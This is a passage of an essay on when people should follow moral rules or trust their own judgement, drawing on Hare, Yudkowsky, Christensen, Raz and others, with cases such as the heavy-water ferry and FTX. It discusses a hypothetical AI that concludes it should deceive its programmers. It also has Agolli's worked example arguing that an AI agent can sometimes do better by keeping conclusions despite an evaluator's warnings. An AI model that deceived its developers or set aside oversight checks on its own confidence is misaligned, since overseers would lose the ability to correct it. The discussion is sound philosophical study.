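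Hare described two imaginary characters, the archangel and the prole. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. He sees all the consequences of every option at once, so he needs only critical thinking. The prole, named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically even when he has time, and has to get his principles from other people. Everyone resembles both to some degree. How far a person should think like an archangel depends on how much he resembles one on that occasion. Hare said philosophy can't settle this, so people have to know themselves. Those who overrate themselves risk becoming "fallen archangels".

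Hare argued for relying on learned principles in the middle of events because people under stress have no time for critical thinking and easily "cook" it to suit themselves. A man who wants to lie his way out of trouble can persuade himself that the lie will do him a lot of good and hardly hurt anyone.

A principle that would have excellent results if people applied it correctly may still be a bad one to teach if they are likely to misapply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of a principle that allows adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. Following it correctly might do more good than never committing adultery. But a would-be Don Juan who accepted it would be too quick to decide that a marriage was breaking up, so a flat prohibition might work better.

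Hare's principles are firm rules that a person can override, though not comfortably. He disliked calling them "rules of thumb" because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt. He imagined smuggling a young woman through the Berlin Wall in his luggage to save her from the East German police. He would be certain that he ought to lie to the guards, but he would still feel guilty about it, and he thought he would be a worse man if he didn't.

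As Elstein explains, Hare thought each person should choose principles to suit their own character and circumstances. Someone who is good at inventing excuses, for example, needs a stricter rule about promises than someone who isn't. So Hare was not a rule consequentialist about choosing principles.

### Williams's objection

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that one person could think at both levels. In 1985, in a passage Elstein quotes, he called it artificial to suppose that a commitment to friendship could alternate with detached reflection "on a timetable prescribed by calm or activity". A woman visits a friend in hospital because she cares about her. If she remembers at the bedside that she values friendship only because it tends to increase well-being, she may find it harder to keep caring in the same way. Williams thought she would have to make herself forget this. In a later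 version of the argument, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that her feelings are a way of seeing the situation, not just a mechanism for producing good results, and that she can't combine this view with the archangel's.

Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactical details, the aim of victory and the principles of war he learned in training, all at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this is true of rules of thumb, but Hare said his own principles were not rules of thumb. The principles of war are, since a commander who has a good reason to divide his forces doesn't feel guilty about it.

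Another reply is that people think at the two levels at different times and so never notice the conflict. *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994) calls this "a sort of mystification", even if it can be made to work. Elstein instead accepts that there may be some inner conflict and asks why that is a problem. He points out that David Hume also thought people value respect for property because it is useful, and approve of it less when they see that it does no good in a particular case. Hume seemed quite content with this.

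Williams's objection is strongest for friendship and love, which people don't usually regard as means to something else. It is weaker for a rule that someone adopts because she distrusts her own judgement. A man who has given up gambling can remember his reasons as he passes a betting shop. Remembering that he always feels sure of winning at such moments helps him to walk past. But it may also lead him to ask whether he is misjudging this particular bet. If he has the rule only because he usually gets bets wrong, he may think he can ignore it when he is sure he has got one right.

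### Yudkowsky's ethical injunctions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human rationality, defended a similar procedure in two 2008 blog essays. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he compared the human brain to corrupted hardware. He suggested that people may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of their group while doing what benefits themselves. For example, revolutionaries often believe they are morally better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, then become corrupt once they have power. If so, a person's impression that seizing power would be good for everyone is little evidence that it would be.

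Yudkowsky's remedy was a rule against cheating to seize power "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". He preferred this odd wording to "even when it seems to" because someone who wants power will answer that seizing it really would benefit the tribe.

*Ethical Injunctions* adds a second reason for rules, which is that some kinds of act occasionally lead to disasters that people leave out of their calculations. Suppose a kind of act usually gains 1 unit but loses 500 units one time in 200. On average, it loses about 1.5 units. Someone who has done it 50 times still has a 78 per cent chance of never having seen the disaster, so they will probably conclude from experience that the act is safe.

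Yudkowsky uses "ethical injunction" to mean a rule against doing something even when it seems right. The one he defended most strongly was against deceiving oneself. He introduced the idea with an AI whose programmers haven't finished building its goals. If the AI concludes that it should deceive them, the most likely explanation is that they made a mistake in its goals, so he would want it to shut down automatically whenever it reached that conclusion. It shouldn't first consider whether shutting down would be best, because it would use the faulty goals to decide. He admitted that he didn't yet know how to build such a system.

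Yudkowsky regarded this as consequentialism applied to ways of thinking, so the rule a mind needs depends on its biases. He imagined creatures who overestimate how much they harm others by benefiting themselves. They would need a rule to benefit themselves even when it seemed wrong, because otherwise they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

He also concluded that a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates would not need the rule that the end doesn't justify the means. He would not want a human to trust their own judgement that they should push one person in front of a train, even if that were the only way to save five others. But he would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI reached that conclusion after considering all the effects, including those on people who heard about the act.

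Yudkowsky thought an AI would not be corrupted by power, because evolution built that tendency into human brains for a specific reason. But machines can acquire other biases in their own favour. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites studies in which language models that were judging answers favoured their own. A commenter on the essay also objected that biased people would have to program and check such a machine. This objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about unbiased machines, but it means that people could rely on the claim only after testing a machine in ways that didn't depend on its builders' confidence in it.

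Another reader pointed out that the difficulty of predicting results is a reason for the rule, as well as bias. An AI with no wish for power could still leave a rare disaster out of its model. The rule would stop applying only if the AI's estimates were accurate about such disasters too.

### Why not put one's errors into the calculation?

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that a person who knows he is biased, and knows that his model leaves out rare disasters, could allow for both and then do whatever comes out best. One reader argued that people should estimate their own sanity as a number and include it in the calculation. This is right in principle. Someone who knew exactly how often he was wrong in each kind of case would do at least as well by using that knowledge as by following a fixed rule, because he could still follow the rule whenever it came out best.

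The difficulty is that he has to supply the figure himself. In the example of the woman with a thousand promises, suppose her wish to get out of them has raised her false-alarm rate to 30 per cent, and a justified breach gains ten times what an unjustified one loses. When she thinks a breach is justified, she should break the promise only if the chance that she is right is above 9 per cent. The true chance is 5 per cent, so if she uses that figure, she will keep the promise. But she may tell herself that she isn't being selfish this time, use the 14 per cent that would be correct if she were unbiased, and break it. If she reasons like this every time, she ends up 134 units worse off than if she had kept every promise, which is the same loss as if she had not tried to correct for her bias.

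Yudkowsky's main reply was to ask, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" Someone who corrects for her own poor judgement could try to correct that correction too, but she would be just as tempted to get it wrong.

Wishful thinking is harder to correct than a constant error. If a man's bathroom scales read two kilos too heavy, he can subtract two. But wishful thinking can adjust to a correction, just as someone who sets his watch ten minutes fast to avoid being late soon learns to allow for the ten minutes. A man who decides to break promises only when he expects to gain more than 12 units may raise his estimate to 13 when he wants to break one.

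Someone who predicts consequences badly will do better if he decides in advance how to correct for his errors and ties the correction to something he can observe. "I will stop if I find someone bleeding at the roadside" leaves him less room for wishful thinking than "I will stop if it does enough good". He can still persuade himself that a scratch counts as bleeding, but that is harder than raising his estimate of the good slightly.

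Yudkowsky said that people shouldn't wait until they are tempted before finding out whether they are wiser than the rules they grew up with. He did not claim that they are always less wise. He also hesitated to endorse injunctions that would hold whatever a person came to believe, and he couldn't condemn the wartime saboteurs who sank a Norwegian ferry with civilians aboard.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

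Philosophers who study rational belief distinguish evidence about a question from higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own thinking is. Christensen (2021), in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, describes a pilot, Amelia, who is flying an unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Sitka, Alaska. She reads her instruments, does a calculation in her head and becomes confident that she does. Then she notices that she is at 11,000 feet, where pilots run a high risk of hypoxia, or lack of oxygen. Hypoxia damages judgement without making people feel impaired, and often makes them feel particularly well. In fact, Amelia isn't affected and her calculation is correct.

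Christensen argues that she should become less confident anyway. She might reason that her instruments and the formula show that she has enough fuel, that she got this answer, and that hypoxia therefore hasn't spoiled her calculation. But she would be relying on the calculation she has reason to doubt. Christensen's independence requirement rules this out. Roughly, people shouldn't rely on a piece of reasoning when judging how reliable their thinking was in producing it.

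The woman who wants to break a promise makes the same mistake if she checks herself for bias by going through her reasons again and concludes that she is unbiased because they convince her. She should instead consider how often she has been wrong in similar cases, whether she is tired and how much she stands to gain, because these facts, like Amelia's altimeter reading, don't depend on the judgement she is checking.

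The drawback of Christensen's advice is that Amelia can't be confident she has enough fuel, even though the readings and the formula in front of her show that she does. Someone on the ground with the same figures could rightly be confident, but Amelia has to judge her own case. Some philosophers think she may remain confident, because her original evidence is as good as ever. But even they need not advise her to fly on to Sitka if she can land somewhere nearer, because running out of fuel could kill her and landing early would only be a nuisance.

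If there were nowhere nearer to land, she could doubt her calculation and still not know what to do. People who distrust their judgement need another way to decide, such as a firm rule. The rule is useful if its good record doesn't depend on how well they are thinking that day.

### Whether the first stage is any more reliable

Someone who predicts badly still has to choose which rule to follow. Hare raised this difficulty in a 1950 essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he said it was "not easier, but more difficult" to decide never to lie than to decide whether to tell a particular lie. He argued that if people can't decide about one lie, they certainly can't decide about countless lies in circumstances they know nothing about.

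He assumed that people choose a rule by judging all the cases it covers. The woman only has to judge whether she is good enough at spotting exceptions to do without the rule, which is easier. In the original example, with equal stakes, she needed a reliability ratio above 49 and had one of 8. She could therefore think herself six times as reliable as she was and still correctly choose the rule. She has less room for error when a justified breach gains ten times what an unjustified one loses. She then needs a ratio of 4.9, and her wish to get out of promises has reduced her actual ratio to about 2.7. If she overestimates it by a factor of two, she will wrongly trust her judgement. A poor predictor can therefore choose well between a rule and her own judgement when one is much better than the other, but not when they are close.

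Deciding calmly in advance should help with haste and temptation. In January, the woman doesn't know which of June's promises she will want to escape, so she can't easily bend the rule to fit. She may still choose a lenient rule because she expects to want exceptions. Yudkowsky noticed that the people who told him they had outgrown their ethical rules always wanted looser ones. If they had been correcting honest mistakes, some should have found their old rules too lax. He met these people by chance, and some were arguing with him, so this is weak evidence about people in general. But anyone can check whether their own revisions all happen to suit them.

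A calm person can still know too little to predict consequences well. The social scientists who forecast changes in American life had data, time and no promise they wanted to get out of, yet their forecasts were usually no more accurate than the best of the simple methods. Neither Hare nor Yudkowsky gave measurements showing that people judge their own reliability better when calm.

Records pooled from many people can supply knowledge that one person lacks, even when calm. Hare's example was the rule of always wearing a seat belt. Few drivers have been in enough severe crashes to learn whether belts help, but statistics cover thousands of crashes. Some people reject the rule because a driver without a belt is occasionally thrown clear of a car that then catches fire. Hare supposed that belts make injury less likely in 95 per cent of severe crashes and more likely in the other 5 per cent,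 and concluded that it would be rational to wear one. This follows unless the average harm from wearing a belt in the 5 per cent is more than 19 times the average benefit in the 95 per cent.

Pooling many people's results also reveals rare disasters. One person who performed the risky act 50 times would probably never see it go wrong, but a thousand such people would together see about 250 disasters. This works only if somebody keeps count. Nobody does so for broken promises, and people may not report results that embarrass them.

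A person can also ask someone else. Hare thought that people who couldn't choose good principles for themselves should get them from others they trusted to do it. An adviser no cleverer than the woman with a thousand promises can still help her, because the adviser doesn't share her wish to get out of them. Suppose she goes back to her original 10 per cent false-alarm rate and breaks a promise only if an equally accurate friend independently agrees. They will both favour breaking the promise in 64 per cent of the exceptions and 1 per cent of the ordinary cases. Over the thousand cases, she will break about 13 promises rightly and 10 wrongly. With equal stakes, she gains about 3 units, whereas she would lose 82 by relying on her own judgement.

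The friend is much less useful if he hears only her side. Suppose he agrees with nine-tenths of her correct suspicions but also with half of her mistaken ones. She will then break about 14 promises rightly and 49 wrongly, a net loss of about 35 units, and would do better to keep every promise. She may also consult whichever friend usually agrees with her. She can avoid both problems by naming the adviser in advance and asking him to hear from the person she made the promise to.

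None of this proves that her thinking in the first stage is reliable. She could ask for a proof, then for a proof that her thinking about that proof was reliable, and so on without end. Christensen agrees with other philosophers that people don't have to justify all their thinking without relying on any of it. But they do have to respect definite evidence that some part of it is unreliable. The woman has such evidence about what she thinks when she wants to get out of a promise, but may have none about what she thinks on a quiet Sunday. If she finds that she adopts absurdly strict rules whenever she feels guilty, she should also distrust what she thinks on Sundays when she feels guilty.

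### Following some judgements and not others

A person who has decided to distrust her judgement may still believe it. Philosophers use the term "epistemic akrasia" for believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified. Christensen describes a detective, Sam, who works late into the night and becomes confident that Lucy stole some jewels. His partner, whom he has good reason to trust, tells him that he almost always misreads forensic evidence when he works late. Sam accepts this and concludes that his evidence probably doesn't point to Lucy, but remains just as confident that she did it.

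Sam is plainly irrational, but Christensen thinks epistemic akrasia can be rational when a belief's lack of justification isn't a sign that it's false. For example, a student's professors might convince him that past experience never justifies a belief, while admitting that beliefs based on it are usually true. He would still have good reason to believe that his sandwich won't poison him, even though he thinks this belief is unjustified.

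Agolli asks whether an AI agent should always give up a conclusion it judges to be unjustified. He imagines 1,000 cases in which an agent has reached a conclusion and an evaluator has warned that its reasoning was probably defective. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 of the conclusions are ill-founded and 100 are well-founded. The agent gains 1 unit for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses 1 for keeping an ill-founded one and gets nothing for giving one up.

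If the agent can't tell which warnings are mistaken, it should always defer to them. But suppose it has an internal signal, such as a level of confidence, that is present in 95 per cent of the cases where its conclusion is well founded and 5 per cent of the cases where it is ill founded. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it gains 50 units. The signal meets the reliability condition, which requires it to appear more than 9 times as often in well-founded cases as in ill-founded ones, because it appears 19 times as often.

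Agolli then adds a part of the agent that judges whether the agent's conclusions are justified. This part can't detect the signal but has some evidence of its own, such as the result of a fallible check. Its judgements are right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. Even so, the last row of the table shows that the agent does worse if it gives up every conclusion this part rejects.

| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
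|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer to the warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never defer | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion when the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Keep it only if the self-assessment also approves | 38 | 1 | +37 |

The self-assessment makes a difference only when it rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep. It does this in 101 cases and is wrong in 57 of them. Most of its 920 correct answers are in cases where the agent would have given up the conclusion anyway.

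Its objections are still useful for deciding what to check. Suppose the agent gains a unit for each correct report and loses one for each wrong report. If it reports all 140 conclusions that it keeps, it scores 50. If it first checks the 101 disputed ones, losing 0.2 units per check, and withholds those that fail, it scores 73.8. The woman who suspects an exception can often check too, by telephoning her friend before she decides.

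Agolli says that his example shows only what is possible. Its result depends on gains and losses being equal, on how accurate the signal is and on how the two kinds of evidence overlap. If the signal appeared in 11 per cent of the ill-founded cases instead of 5, the agent would keep 99 ill-founded conclusions and 95 well-founded ones, and would do better to defer every time.

Agolli cites evidence that language models contain information about their errors that they don't report. In one study, a simple program that read a model's internal states separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers asked the model whether its answers were true, it scored 0.74. But a correct answer can come from bad reasoning, and no study has measured a signal of good reasoning that survives a credible warning. Agolli doesn't claim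 any existing system has one.

It is also doubtful whether people have such a signal. Agolli discusses the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who thinks people can't normally learn to ignore only misleading warnings. A climber who double-checked her equipment only when she had made a mistake would have to be sensitive to mistakes she hadn't noticed. Agolli answers that an imperfect ability could be enough. About a tenth of the bail judges did better than the risk score while overruling its recommendations as often as their colleagues did, so some people can tell when there is good reason to depart from a rule, at least in their own line of work.

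The woman can't tell whether she is one of them by how convincing her reasons feel, because she was convinced in the 98 false alarms too. To find out, she would have to write down each suspicion before acting on it, note what made the case look exceptional, and later check as many of the suspicions as possible. If one kind of reason proved right often enough given the stakes, she could add it to her rule as an exception before she was next tempted to break the rule.

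## When to break a rule that seems wrong in the case at hand

However carefully someone chooses her rules, one will eventually seem to require the worse act. Smart thought an act utilitarian should then break it. In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams, he argued that someone who values a rule for the happiness it brings is guilty of rule worship if he keeps it when he knows that breaking it would bring more happiness this time.

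Smart rejected two arguments for keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good. The first is that keeping the rule is best in most cases, which is irrelevant if this case is different. The second is that it is better for everybody to keep the rule than for nobody to, which ignores the possibility that only some people will keep it. Smart also took up an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. If breaking a rule in certain circumstances does more good, a better rule would make an exception for them, so anyone who keeps improving the rule will end up with one that requires exactly what act utilitarianism requires. Smart added that no list of exceptions could cover every unforeseen situation, and concluded that the only rule sure to match act utilitarianism is "maximize probable benefit".

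Smart's charge of rule worship succeeds against someone who knows he has found an exception. An example is a man who has promised to meet a friend's train, hears that the railway has cancelled it, and drives to the station anyway because he promised.

The charge of rule worship is much weaker against someone who only believes he has found an exception. The woman with a thousand promises thought she had found one 114 times and was wrong 98 times. If she keeps her promises because of that record, she expects keeping them to bring more happiness, so she isn't putting a rule ahead of happiness. Smart gave the example of a man who has informally promised to take one job and is tempted by another that pays more. The man may underestimate the harm of breaking his word and overestimate the good he could do in the better-paid job, so he may do better to trust the accepted rule. Smart thought Moore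 exaggerated both the usefulness of rules and people's bias, but he agreed that Moore's position had a rational basis and was not rule worship.

The charge still applies to anyone who keeps a rule when her evidence of an exception is good enough for the stakes.

### Reasons not to act on one's own weighing

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a different account of what rules do. People usually decide by weighing their reasons for and against an act. Raz argued that they also have exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on some of those other reasons. *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* (Perry, 1989) describes his example of a soldier ordered to do something he thinks is unjustified. The soldier treats the order as a reason not to act on his own view, rather than as one more consideration to weigh. If he disobeys and turns out to be right, his officer will have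 mixed feelings, because the soldier chose the better act but wasn't supposed to act on his own judgment.

Raz thought rules work in the same way. A rule against breaking promises is useful because it already reflects the good and harm that usually follow from breaking them, so someone who weighs the harm to a friend alongside the rule counts that harm twice. On Raz's view, the woman may still conclude that breaking her promise would be better, as long as she doesn't act on that conclusion. A rule can also exclude only some reasons. Her promise might exclude her own inconvenience as a reason to break it, but not a cyclist's injuries.

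Raz's test for whether to accept someone's authority is close to the reliability condition. Under this test, a person should follow another's directives if doing so is likely to help her comply with the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgement would. A consequentialist can apply the test to rules and measure compliance by results.

Hurd (1991), in *Challenging Authority*, objects to one of Raz's main examples, in which an exhausted woman has until the end of the evening to accept or refuse a risky business deal. Raz held that her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own judgment of the deal, so she should refuse. Hurd answers that the woman's tiredness is only evidence that the deal has drawbacks she hasn't noticed, and that she can include that likelihood when she weighs the deal.

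Raz and Hurd will usually give the tired woman the same advice, but they may disagree if the deal looks extraordinarily good. On Raz's account, she shouldn't act on the apparent profit, however large, while on Hurd's she should lower her estimate to allow for her tiredness and accept if the deal is still worthwhile. Hurd's account better explains what it is rational to believe, and it fits Smith and Winkler's way of correcting optimistic estimates. But someone too tired to judge a contract may also be too tired to decide how far to distrust herself, and then Raz's advice is safer.

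### Clear mistakes and great ones

A bad predictor gains little from a rule that he drops whenever it seems mistaken. Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and large ones, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), avoids some of this difficulty. In his example, someone adds up about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them is a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though the error may be tiny. Another total may be off by thousands, and nobody will notice without redoing the sum.

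Someone who predicts consequences badly should break a promise when keeping it would clearly be a mistake, even a small one. If he has promised to meet a friend at the station and the friend's train isn't running, he can see at once that there is no point in going. A promise to support a charity for ten years might do great harm, but he could find this out only through the kind of long calculation that he does badly. Making exceptions only for clear mistakes lets him keep most promises without calculating, whereas making them for great mistakes would require him to calculate the results of every promise.

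Perry points out that when a mistake is clear, it is easy to notice that something may be wrong and easy to become fairly sure that it is. These don't always go together. A man who has promised to keep a friend's illness secret may notice that the friend has stopped taking his pills. He can easily suspect that keeping the secret is now a mistake, but he may find it hard to be sure.

Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that Raz neglected cases where an authority's mistake is neither obvious nor undetectable. He imagines a government that reasonably bans travel between districts during a pandemic. A woman's sick relative lives a few streets away, across a district boundary, and can't get proper care. She is no expert on epidemics, but she knows that officials had to draw the line somewhere and probably had no special reason to draw it between these two homes. She should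 go and help. If the relative lived much further away, and visiting meant stopping at petrol stations and perhaps a hotel, the answer would be less obvious, and Quigley thinks she should consider both the risks of the journey and how far she can trust the authorities.

He suggests that people allow for bias by requiring more confidence before they disobey a rule, perhaps 75 per cent instead of 51. Raz had considered a similar idea and rejected it. Suppose a rule answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, a woman answers them correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When she disagrees with the rule, she is right only about 21 per cent of the time. If she is no more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, requiring more confidence will make her disobey less often, but she will still be wrong about 79 per cent of the time when she disobeys.

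Quigley replies that people often have extra information about a particular case. Suppose the woman can recognise a kind of case in which she is right 97 per cent of the time, while the rule is still right 90 per cent of the time. She is right in about 78 per cent of the cases where her judgement and the rule differ, so she should follow her own judgement. Whether to demand more confidence before she breaks the rule therefore depends on whether her confidence reflects real information.

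Quigley would have people obey rules out of a habit that certain signs can interrupt, instead of treating the rules as exclusionary. A driver on a familiar road pays little attention to her driving until a child runs out. Someone who keeps promises by habit might stop to think only when she notices an injury, a contradiction or some other sign. Someone who predicts consequences badly should choose these signs in advance.

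### What a rule-maker may reasonably demand

Hurd describes a driver who waits at a red light in the middle of the night even though he can see that it is safe to cross. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that the state may have good reason to demand that such a driver wait, even if the driver has no good reason to do so. Schauer called this the asymmetry of authority.

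Suppose 1,000 drivers think they can see that the road is clear. 990 of them are right, and each would save a minute by crossing. The other ten are tired or drunk and would crash, each losing the equivalent of 1,000 minutes. If they all follow their own judgement, they save 990 minutes and lose 10,000. A legislator who can't tell the drivers apart should therefore require all of them to stop and fine any who don't. But a sober driver who can see a mile of empty desert road in every direction is much less likely to crash than the average driver in this group, so his only reasons to wait are the fine and the example he might set.

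Schauer accepted that the legislator and the driver can disagree without either being irrational. This partly answers Smart's charge of rule worship, because someone who makes or enforces a rule isn't worshipping it when she insists that people keep it even in exceptional cases. But this doesn't defend a driver who keeps the rule when he knows he is the exception.

The same disagreement can arise within one person. A woman who decides in January to keep all her promises is like the legislator, and when she considers breaking one in June, she is like the driver. Her good reason for adopting the rule does not by itself give her a reason to keep a particular promise if she can now see that breaking it would be better. But she should usually keep it, because the ten drivers who would have crashed also thought they could see that the road was clear. In January she can also give herself another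 reason to follow the rule by telling her friends about it, because breaking it will then damage her reputation.

### Four grounds for an override

Consequentialists who keep firm rules usually allow some grounds for breaking them. When two rules conflict, a person has to break one, so she must use her own judgement even if she doesn't trust it. Smart pointed out that any theory with several duties needs some way of weighing them, so this problem isn't unique to utilitarians.

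But people can also invent conflicts. Hurd imagines a man who promises to look after his mother so that his sister can take a holiday. His mother dislikes being alone and is frightened of having a stranger care for her. After a few days the son gets tired of it and hires a carer. He could tell himself that he also had a duty to his employer, or that his mother deserved professional care. He should first ask whether he would have thought of these duties if he had been enjoying her company. Telephoning his sister would help more than waiting a day, when he would probably be even more tired of it. She knows how their mother reacts to strangers, and he made the promise to her. He could also have the carer come for one afternoon while he stayed in the house, and change his mind if his mother was upset.

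Another reason to break a rule is that its track record doesn't cover the situation. But someone who wants an exception can make any case look new by describing it in enough detail. As a check, he can ask what made the rule useful and whether that is missing now. Promises, for example, are useful because people trust them, and the day on which he made one doesn't change that. Emergencies don't always justify breaking a rule. Quigley cites the philosopher David Estlund's example of a flight attendant giving orders after a plane crash, when passengers have particularly good reason to obey because there is little time to think.

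Delay and small trials are especially useful in new conditions, because people can learn from them. Suppose breaking an old rule has a 30 per cent chance of gaining 20 units and a 70 per cent chance of losing 10. Breaking it outright loses 1 unit on average. If people could first run a trial that used up 1 unit and reliably showed the result, they would gain 5 units on average, because they would break the rule only if the trial showed a gain. Biased people can still misuse a trial by continuing it after it has failed, so they should decide beforehand what result would make them stop.

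A plain factual error is harder to abuse as a reason to break a rule, because other people can check it. Meehl's broken leg is this kind of evidence. Quigley's example is from early 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that face masks would not help most people, but also that medical staff needed them. The academic Zeynep Tufekci, who had no medical credentials, argued in the New York Times that this made no sense as advice to individuals, and the agency changed its position that April. Someone with a weak immune system could have noticed the contradiction without knowing anything about viruses.

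People who want to disobey can still exaggerate what an error proves. As Quigley notes, the agency's mistake about masks was not a good reason to distrust its advice about vaccines. Someone may also check the facts only when he dislikes a rule, and keep checking until he finds something wrong. Before acting, he should show the supposed error to someone with no stake in the outcome. This usually takes little time, and if he is reluctant, he should be more suspicious of his motives.

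Enormous stakes are in theory the strongest reason to break a rule, but they are also the easiest to abuse. If a justified breach gains 1,000 times what an unjustified one loses, the reliability condition implies that a person should break the rule whenever the chance that the breach is justified exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. Someone who wants to break a rule can therefore justify it by imagining a large enough catastrophe, and if the probability seems too low, he can imagine a larger one. A rule that allows exceptions to prevent disasters, like Hooker's, is open to the same abuse.

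High stakes can also be a reason to keep a rule. Quigley considers a bomber pilot near the end of the Second World War. Defenders of bombing cities appealed to the enormous stakes to justify killing civilians, arguing that the cruelty itself would end the war sooner and save lives overall. The pilot can't easily tell whether they are right, and armies have good reason to expect obedience. But Quigley thinks the pilot should at least deliberate before joining a nuclear attack when the war is largely won.

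Someone who wants to break a rule because the stakes are enormous should have evidence that the danger is real and that breaking the rule would reduce it. He should ask people who don't already share his fears to check that evidence. If breaking the rule would do permanent harm, he should wait as long as the danger allows. But if the disaster may happen tomorrow, waiting is risky, and there may be no reversible step that would prevent the disaster.

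### The heavy-water ferry

In February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs had to make such a decision. Germany was moving its supply of heavy water, which its scientists wanted for a nuclear reactor, out of a plant it had captured at Rjukan, Norway. The barrels had to cross Lake Tinn on the *Hydro*, a ferry that also carried civilians.

Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* retells the story from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). The ferry's watchman discovered Knut Haukelid and his companions after they had slipped aboard to sabotage it. Haukelid said they were escaping from the Gestapo, and the watchman agreed to overlook them. Haukelid considered warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission. The ferry sank in the deepest part of the lake on 20 February. Eighteen people died, most of them Norwegian civilians, and 29 survived.

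Yudkowsky declines to condemn the sinking, although he tells the story just after proposing a rule never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if doing so seems right.

The saboteurs had no reversible option. They would probably have had no second chance once the barrels reached Germany, and they couldn't bring back anyone who drowned. But they did seek advice. They radioed London to ask whether destroying the water was worth the reprisals local people might suffer, and London replied that it was. They also chose a Sunday sailing, when fewer people would be aboard. They had little to gain personally and were risking their lives. Some passengers were likely to be their neighbours, so wishful thinking was more likely to make them call off the attack than go ahead with it.

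The officials in London who advised Haukelid knew more than he did about the danger of a German bomb, but they were not impartial, because they would not be on the ferry or suffer the reprisals.

Suppose they expected the sinking to kill 20 people and thought a German bomb would kill 100,000. The sinking would then save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a bomb by more than 0.02 percentage points. Anyone can get this result by assuming a large enough death toll from the bomb, so the evidence for the danger matters more than the arithmetic. The Allies had some evidence, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Germany had greatly increased the plant's production of heavy water during the war.

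The danger was much smaller than they feared. The barrels contained about half a ton of heavy water, and a working reactor would have needed about five tons. Germany had also decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme. The sinking was therefore probably wrong judged by its actual results, but it was defensible given what the Allies could reasonably expect in 1944.

Haukelid decided separately not to warn the watchman. A warning might have saved the watchman's life, but it could also have wrecked the operation if he had told anyone. If Haukelid was right about the stakes, even a small increase in that risk outweighed one life. He had to judge this in a few moments and could consult nobody outside the group, so the case for staying silent is weaker than the case for the sinking.

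### FTX and "naive consequentialism"

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said that he was getting rich in order to give his money away. He became a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and time to do as much good as possible. In November 2022 FTX collapsed because it couldn't repay its customers. A year later a jury in New York convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors had shown that he spent customers' deposits on investments, political donations and the debts of his trading firm, Alameda Research. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

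The jury had to decide whether Bankman-Fried intended to defraud people, not whether he thought doing so would be good for the world. He denied committing fraud. The most direct evidence of his moral reasoning came from Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda. She testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that utilitarian justifications of rules against lying and stealing didn't work. She said he believed the only moral rule that mattered was to maximise utility.

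Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her account is consistent with what Bankman-Fried had said in public. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said that, with some qualifications, he would take it repeatedly. Each bet raises the expected value by 2 per cent, but the chance that the world survives ten of them is about 0.1 per cent. His willingness to take such risks is a different fault from predicting badly, since someone could know the odds exactly and still accept the bet.

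He also may not have been sincere. Soon after the collapse, he messaged the journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. If so, he may have been an ordinary fraudster, and his crimes show little about consequentialism. If he did believe he was acting for the greater good, he had the bias that worried Moore and Yudkowsky, because the same acts made him rich and powerful. And because he hid them, he couldn't get advice from the people they would harm.

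Many effective altruists responded by condemning "naive consequentialism", which usually means acting on a simple estimate of the results while ignoring indirect effects and one's own unreliability. The standard example is a surgeon who kills a patient and uses the organs to save two others, forgetting that people will stop trusting hospitals. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, pointed out that he had already warned against naive calculations that seem to justify harming people, and had written that they are almost never correct in practice.

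Some consequentialists complain that people now use the phrase "naive consequentialism" to end arguments. They object to the assumption that everyone is biased towards breaking rules. For example, a campaigner might fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Somebody tells him that the best way to slow its development is to write alarming articles about its water and electricity use, but he doesn't find those concerns convincing. He has nothing to gain from writing the articles, and he is proud of his honesty. People also tend to condemn those who break moral rules more harshly than those who keep them. He may therefore be biased against the plan, and dismissing it as naive consequentialism doesn't show that it would do more harm than good.

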